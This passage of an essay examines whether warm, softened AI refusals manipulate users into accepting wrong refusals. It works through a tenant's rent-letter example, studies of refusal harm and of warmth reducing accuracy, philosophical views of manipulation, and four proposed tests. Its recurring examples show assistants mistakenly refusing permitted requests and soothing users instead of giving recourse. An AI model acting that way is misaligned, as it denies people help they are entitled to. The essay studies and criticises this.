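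Wording C may also make the tenant feel better, but she still doesn't have her letter, while the developer avoids an argument. If she later learned that the law was on her side, she probably wouldn't be grateful that the assistant had calmed her down.

An assistant can't limit its calming language to the refusals that are right, because it can't tell which ones those are. It can much more easily notice that someone is distressed and tell them what they can do next.

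Distress doesn't always make C acceptable, though. A frightened man who has vomited soon after taking his heart medicine might ask an assistant whether to take another dose. Suppose the assistant wrongly treats this as a request it must refuse and offers only sympathy. He is in distress and possibly in danger, so he has a better claim to kindness than the tenant does. But he also needs an answer quickly, and if the kindness makes him feel looked after, he may not ring a pharmacist. Under a crisis protocol, a responder would calm him in order to get him to the help he needs.

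### Refusal as the start of a repair

A chatbot can treat a refusal as the start of a repair and help people sort it out instead of consoling them. Doing this while being kind may be difficult for chatbots. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* reports tests in which a program played emotional users, based on 298 written dialogues, who became more heated and then more weary as the conversation went on. The chatbots generally stayed polite, but they became less able to combine empathy with a clear position, and sometimes one undermined the other. Because the users were simulated, the study can't show how real people would have reacted.

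*Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) describes three parts of a "repair", a technical term from the study of conversation: a source of trouble, a signal that something is wrong, and a solution. The trouble can be anything the speakers treat as a problem, even if it is correct, so the term applies to both right and wrong refusals. In the rent letter, the trouble is the assistant's claim about the law. Under B or D, the assistant invites the signal, the tenant gives it by pasting in the statute, and the assistant completes the repair by writing the notice. If the refusal had been correct, the repair might have ended with her understanding why. Under C, the tenant has to start the repair herself, without knowing what the trouble is.

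People generally prefer to let speakers correct their own mistakes. A polite tenant might therefore wait for the assistant to reconsider, but it won't do so unless she writes something. Explicitly inviting her to object avoids this problem.

*Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026), which compares language models with clinicians, distinguishes getting a task moving again from mending a relationship. A reply can be accurate and still leave someone feeling dismissed. This is a fair criticism of wording B, which tells the tenant how to get her letter but doesn't acknowledge her three weeks in the cold. Wording C acknowledges those weeks but doesn't tell her how to get the letter. Wording D does both, which is the best argument for keeping its warm sentences.

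In *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, users actively tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of the conversations that ran into friction. The outcome was productive 81.5% of the time when they challenged the model's reasoning and 76.8% when they corrected a factual error. Rewording the request was less reliable and made no progress in about a fifth of cases. The tenant's chances could be lower, because friction includes misunderstandings and poor answers as well as refusals, and people may challenge a model mainly when they know they are right. But if her chances are close to these figures, a reply that discourages her from challenging the assistant could easily keep her from getting the letter.

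A repair also requires something that can change its answer. If a separate filter has blocked the request, the filter will still block it even if the tenant pastes in the whole statute. Inviting her to argue would waste her time, and the assistant would do better to send her straight to a person who can overrule the filter or to the advice service.

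## How to tell considerate wording from manipulative softening

Removing all warmth from refusals so that they don't discourage legitimate objections would hurt some users. Someone who has just told a chatbot about a bereavement may take "I can't help with that" as a judgement on them, even if the refusal is right. Anyone designing tests for manipulative wording should therefore first give fair consideration to the case for kind wording.

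### What a cold refusal can do

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied refusals in conversations about mental health. They surveyed 32 people who use AI systems for support and 21 mental health professionals, all in the United States, and then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the surveyed users had experienced a refusal.

One woman said that her first refusal felt awful and made her ashamed. A man felt he was losing a friend. Another man had remarked that one drink now tires him more than several did when he was young. The assistant replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor, which he found infantilising. He also stopped feeling safe, because the assistant no longer seemed to be on his side and he wondered what would happen to the things he had told it. By his account he hadn't asked for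 medical advice, so the refusal was probably a mistake. A person who feels watched is unlikely to volunteer the facts that would correct such a mistake.

The professionals worried about people who were already distressed. One expected a hopeless or depressed user to conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

These interviews are good evidence that a refusal can shame or isolate someone, but they can't show how often it happens. The participants volunteered, and the examples Tang and colleagues showed them came mostly from news stories and Reddit posts, which tend to be complaints. Even so, the average ratings were close to neutral, at 3.64 from users and 4.07 from professionals on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The study also didn't compare warm and cold versions of the same refusal, so we don't know whether warmer wording would have kept anyone from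 feeling ashamed.

Some users' comments count against gentleness. Tang and colleagues use "soft refusal" to mean a reply that steers the conversation to another topic, not a refusal that expresses regret. The woman who had felt ashamed called soft refusals "camouflaged" and came to prefer hard ones, because she could at least tell when one had happened.

She also liked a line from Replika, a companion app: "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." It puts the fault on the system, so the user doesn't feel blamed. But if the company has simply banned the topic, the line is misleading because it implies that the user should wait, when complaining might be more useful. The least hurtful wording may sometimes also be the least informative about what users can do.

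### A proposal for compassionate refusals

*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) uses the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the psychological harm done when a chatbot's safety rules suddenly end an emotional conversation. Therapists regard ending treatment without a transition as abandonment. Ni and Yang think a user who relies on a chatbot may experience a sudden refusal similarly, and may then be less willing to seek help from anyone.

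One proposal is for the assistant to refuse in stages. It explains its limits before any sensitive topic comes up. When one does, it acknowledges the user's feelings, explains the rule in plain language, offers two to four safe options, and makes clear that the limit comes from its design and isn't the user's fault. It then helps the user plan what to do next and checks that the plan suits them.

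The proposal is based on counselling theory. The only new data is one anonymised post on the social network RedNote, in which a user described an empathetic conversation that a safety warning cut short. Ni and Yang call their protocol a hypothesis and ask for randomised trials, which should also check whether the compassionate steps prolong dangerous conversations. They disclose that Ni founded a company that works on AI in education and mental health.

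A critic of softening would dislike some of the details. The assistant soothes the user before it mentions the rule. In the sample wording, it then says its rules "might limit this topic", although the system has already flagged the conversation. The checklist also includes a tone that doesn't sound scripted, even though the wording is scripted. But a user who knows the limits beforehand, hears the rule and chooses the next step is much better off than one who receives wording C of the rent letter.

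Warmth might help to correct wrong refusals. The assistant often lacks a fact that the user could supply, and a tenant who feels accused of cheating her landlord may leave without supplying it, when she might have come back with the statute if she had felt welcome. Two of the users Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted the assistant to ask what they meant before refusing, and one of them took her questions to a rival chatbot after a refusal. Nobody has tested whether users supply more facts after warm refusals than after cold ones. If they do, that could outweigh any reluctance to argue that warmth causes, which would make premise 2 of the charge false.

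### Warmth and accuracy

Making a model warmer can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama, on 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations. They had rewritten the chatbot's messages to be warmer without changing the content. They then tested the models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

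The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models on all four tasks. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine, and averaged 7.4 after adjustment for differences between tasks and models. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, of 10 to 30 points. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question.

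Two of the models were also trained on cold, blunt replies. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the warmth seems to be responsible rather than the extra training.

A tenant might write, unhappily, that her landlord says withholding rent is illegal and she supposes he is right. A warm model would be more likely to agree, and so might refuse to write her the letter. This readiness to agree could help her if she argued back, but it would also help people whose objections are mistaken. This is an extrapolation, because Ibrahim and colleagues tested factual questions, not wrong refusals. They did find that warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates. All five models they tested date from 2024, and the effect may be smaller in current ones.

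The finding is a stronger argument against training a whole model to be warm than against adding a kind sentence to a refusal. A developer could have a model without warmth training make the decision and write the explanation, then add the sympathy afterwards. The developer should probably keep these steps separate, because instructing a model to be warm also raised its error rate, though by less than training did and less consistently.

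### Whether manipulation is always wrong

If a softened refusal is manipulative but also correct, whether the developer has done anything wrong depends on how strictly one reads premise 4. Noggle sets out several positions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and a suggestion from the interviews can illustrate them. One professional told Tang and colleagues that an assistant could give a user in distress a list of services and later ask which ones she had called. People don't like to disappoint someone they have a relationship with, so she might call one to avoid letting the assistant down. Assume that this is manipulation, that the assistant was right to refuse her original request, and that the call does her good.

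Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong, because that would forbid an interrogator to manipulate a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. If it is always wrong, however, the assistant shouldn't do it.

A milder view is that manipulation is "pro tanto" wrong, meaning it always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. The assistant may then play on the user's feelings if that is what gets her to call. But if offering her a choice between a phone line and a text line would work as well, the developer ought to choose that instead. Manipulation looks harder to justify in an ordinary correct refusal, because there is less to outweigh the wrong. If a user's request is unlawful, the assistant can tell him so in one sentence and doesn't need to manage his mood.

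On a third view, manipulation is only "prima facie" wrong. We should presume that it is wrong, but the circumstances can cancel that presumption entirely, and then there is no reason to look for another method. Marcia Baron combines the last two views. She thinks some manipulation isn't wrong at all, and the rest is wrong unless something outweighs it. Tricking an opponent in a football match plausibly belongs to the first group, and so might comforting someone who is frightened. An apology that a company designed to stop complaints seems to belong to the second. Cohen, who regards much manipulation as harmless, wouldn't presume that manipulation is wrong.

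A correct refusal doesn't necessarily cancel the presumption, even though the user has lost nothing she was entitled to. Most people think that manipulating someone for her own good also needs a justification, so harm can't be the only thing that makes manipulation wrong. Claudia Mills writes that for a manipulator "a bad reason can work as well as, or better than, a good one". If manipulation is wrong because it treats people's reasons merely as tools for influencing them, then a company that chose its apology to quiet people has wronged the user with the unlawful request in the same way as the tenant.

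Patricia Greenspan's view is more flexible. She thinks manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of a relationship. Someone who asks for a legal notice expects a straight answer about the law, while someone who confides in a companion app may also expect comfort.

A developer chooses the same wording for correct and mistaken refusals, so it can't defend that wording by pointing to one refusal that turned out to be correct.

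### Four tests

These positions are about how bad manipulation is, but a developer also needs to recognise it. Four questions can help, though each sometimes leads to the wrong answer.

1. Would the designer be content to disclose why the warmth is there?
2. With the warmth removed, are the reasons for accepting the refusal as good as they seemed?
3. Does the refusal say plainly that it is one, and give recourse?
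4. Would the designer keep the wording if it turned out to raise the number of appeals?

The disclosure test adapts Dowding and Oprea's by asking how the designer would feel about disclosure instead of how users would react to it. Manipulators usually have something to hide, so a designer who wants fewer complaints would rather not say so. The test fails when the designer isn't embarrassed by that aim. An insurer might boast to its shareholders that sympathetic refusals have cut appeals by a fifth, and state it in its terms and conditions. Policyholders with good claims would still be giving up despite this full disclosure.

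Users can apply the removal test by reading a refusal without its warm wording. Sympathy isn't evidence about tenancy law, so if a refusal looks less convincing without it, the sympathy has made the reasons look better than they are. But a kind sentence can also correct a misunderstanding. The user with the embarrassing rash might suspect the assistant of prudishness and ignore its advice to see a doctor, unless it adds that there is nothing shameful about the question. The refusal looks worse without that sentence, so under this test it counts against the designer, even though it only removed a false suspicion.

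The fourth question is what the designer would do if the facts were different. Suppose a company tests wording C and finds that users appeal more often, perhaps because they feel encouraged. If the company drops the wording for that reason, it was probably using the warmth to keep people quiet, but if it keeps the wording because users feel better treated, it was not trying to reduce appeals. Like Klenk's conditions for careful influence, this test concerns choices that may have left records.

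The test can give the wrong result when arguing is itself dangerous. Ni and Yang want to know whether compassionate steps prolong high-risk conversations. If a trial showed that these steps led suicidal users to spend longer arguing for information they had been refused, a developer might drop the steps out of concern for those users, and would then fail the test without having manipulated anyone.

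### Recourse that doesn't work

The third test is based on what the user can do after reading the refusal. If she knows that the assistant has refused and how to get the decision changed, the warm wording is less likely to mislead her about either. However, a refusal can pass this test even if its advice is useless.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the United States. The family has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a home it could live in, either of which disqualifies it. A language model explains the decision by citing the assets. The explanation is true and refers to the right regulation. The family brings its assets below the limit and applies again, but the agency turns it down because of the home.

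Arunkumar treats each independent reason for a denial as a set of facts. An explanation offers working recourse only if it cites at least one fact from every set, not counting facts that define the request itself. In the housing case, the sets are {assets} and {home}. They share no facts, so an explanation that cites only one of them can't help the family. If two reasons did share a fact, changing that fact could be enough.

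Arunkumar had 20 models explain denials under seven sets of rules, which covered access to software as well as food assistance, public housing and student aid. In the cases chosen to have several reasons for denial, among explanations that fully cited a true reason, 37% would still have left the person refused after following them. The leading commercial models gave working recourse in 92 to 99% of these cases, but their average fell to 84% when four or more independent reasons applied. Telling a model to name every rule that caused the denial helped all 14 open models that had been getting less than 90% right.

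Checking whether an explanation is true doesn't show whether acting on it would get the request allowed. Three models acting as judges rated the reasons as correct in 84 to 89% of cases, and those ratings hardly distinguished the explanations that would work from the ones that wouldn't. When Arunkumar asked directly whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge nearly always told them apart.

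The applications in this study were synthetic, and the models were explaining decisions made by fixed rules, not refusals of their own. But the same problem could easily arise with the rent letter. Suppose the assistant wrongly treats withholding rent as illegal and any letter that threatens a landlord's income as harassment. Under B or D, the tenant pastes in the statute as invited, and the assistant refuses again because it considers the letter harassment. A developer can check for this by pasting in the statute and seeing whether the assistant then writes the letter. The third test should therefore cover both whether the reply mentions recourse and whether that recourse works.

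### The tests applied

In addition to the four wordings, the table includes a fifth refusal for the woman who wants to die and asks about her tablets. The assistant replies, "I'm so sorry you are in this much pain. I won't answer that, because I don't want to help you come to harm. You can talk to a crisis line now, and I can help you plan what to say."

| Test | A: bare | B: reason and recourse | C: warmth only | D: warmth, reason and recourse | Person in distress |
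|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content to disclose the purpose? | No warmth to explain | No warmth to explain | Depends on the purpose | Depends on the purpose | Yes, to calm her so that she can get help |
| Reasons as good without the warmth? | It gives none | Nothing to remove | No, because none are left | Yes, the same as in B | Yes, the danger is just as clear |
| Plain, with recourse? | Plain, but no recourse | Yes, if the assistant really reconsiders | Plain, but no recourse | Yes, on the same condition as B | Yes, if she can use the crisis line |
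| Kept if it raised appeals? | No warmth to keep | No warmth to keep | Not if low complaints are the point | Probably, since it invites objections | Yes, unless arguing put her in more danger |

C does badly on the second and third tests even if the designer meant well. That makes it a poor refusal, but only the first and fourth tests show whether it is manipulative. A has no warmth, yet it also fails the third test because it gives the tenant no recourse. Failing that test therefore doesn't prove manipulation.

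D passes the second test even though its reason is false. This is the right result, because removing the sympathy wouldn't correct the error.

Users can't see a designer's purpose, so they can't apply the first and fourth tests themselves. But a designer who wanted to silence users would gain much less from D than from C, because D tells users how to object. A company that can't prove its good intentions can therefore offer some reassurance by giving users an effective way to contest refusals.

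The refusal to the person in distress is good, though the crisis line may not help her. The woman who preferred hard refusals told Tang and colleagues that she avoids 988, the American crisis line, because it once checked her location and she feared a call could bring the police to someone's door. A man who lived ten minutes from a crisis centre was angry at first when ChatGPT told him to get help, but later thought it had been right. An assistant could ask the person in distress which kind of help she would be willing to use before suggesting one.

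### What developers have published

*Claude's Constitution*, as it stood in June 2026, describes how Anthropic wants its general-access models to behave, though Anthropic admits that they don't always do so. Claude should by default be willing to tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere, whatever instructions it has from a business that uses it. It doesn't have to give its reasons, but it should be open about declining, like a "transparent conscientious objector". Anthropic also considers it a fault to water down what someone asked for without telling them why, which rules out vague partial answers that users mistake for help.

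This covers the first half of the third test but only part of the second half. Wording A would satisfy it, because the tenant knows she has to go elsewhere. The passages on declining don't require Claude to tell her how to get the decision changed, and without a reason she may not know what to contest.

Under Anthropic's honesty rules, Claude shouldn't tell even the white lies that people use to spare each other's feelings, and it shouldn't mislead by implication. "Three weeks without heating sounds miserable" would be fine by this standard, but "I really wish I could" is doubtful. Anthropic says it is uncertain about Claude's nature, so it might not call the wish false, but the phrase would still mislead a tenant who took it to mean that the assistant had no choice.

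The company defines manipulation as trying to influence people by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. It allows appeals to emotion that are "accurate and relevant", a standard close to the removal test. The sympathy in C is accurate but not relevant to whether withholding rent is legal. Even so, C might not count as manipulation under this definition, because it doesn't bypass the tenant's reasoning. C is easier to fault under the rule against misleading implications.

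OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how models behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier edition, gave the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and said the edition was meant to cover every reason OpenAI had for wanting its models to refuse. A public list of reasons can help someone contest a refusal, provided the assistant tells her which one it is relying on.

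A warm default style may not carry over much into refusals, since GPT-5.3 hardly ever apologised in the refusals that Li and colleagues studied. If the style did carry over without anyone deciding that it should, the company would easily pass the disclosure test, because it has already published the style and describes it as a way of being approachable.

The published standards discussed here don't commit either company to anything like the fourth test. They describe how a model should treat the person it is talking to, whereas the fourth test concerns what the company does when it learns how its wording affects appeals. A model could follow every rule on honesty while its developer chose, from several honest wordings, the one that drew the fewest complaints.
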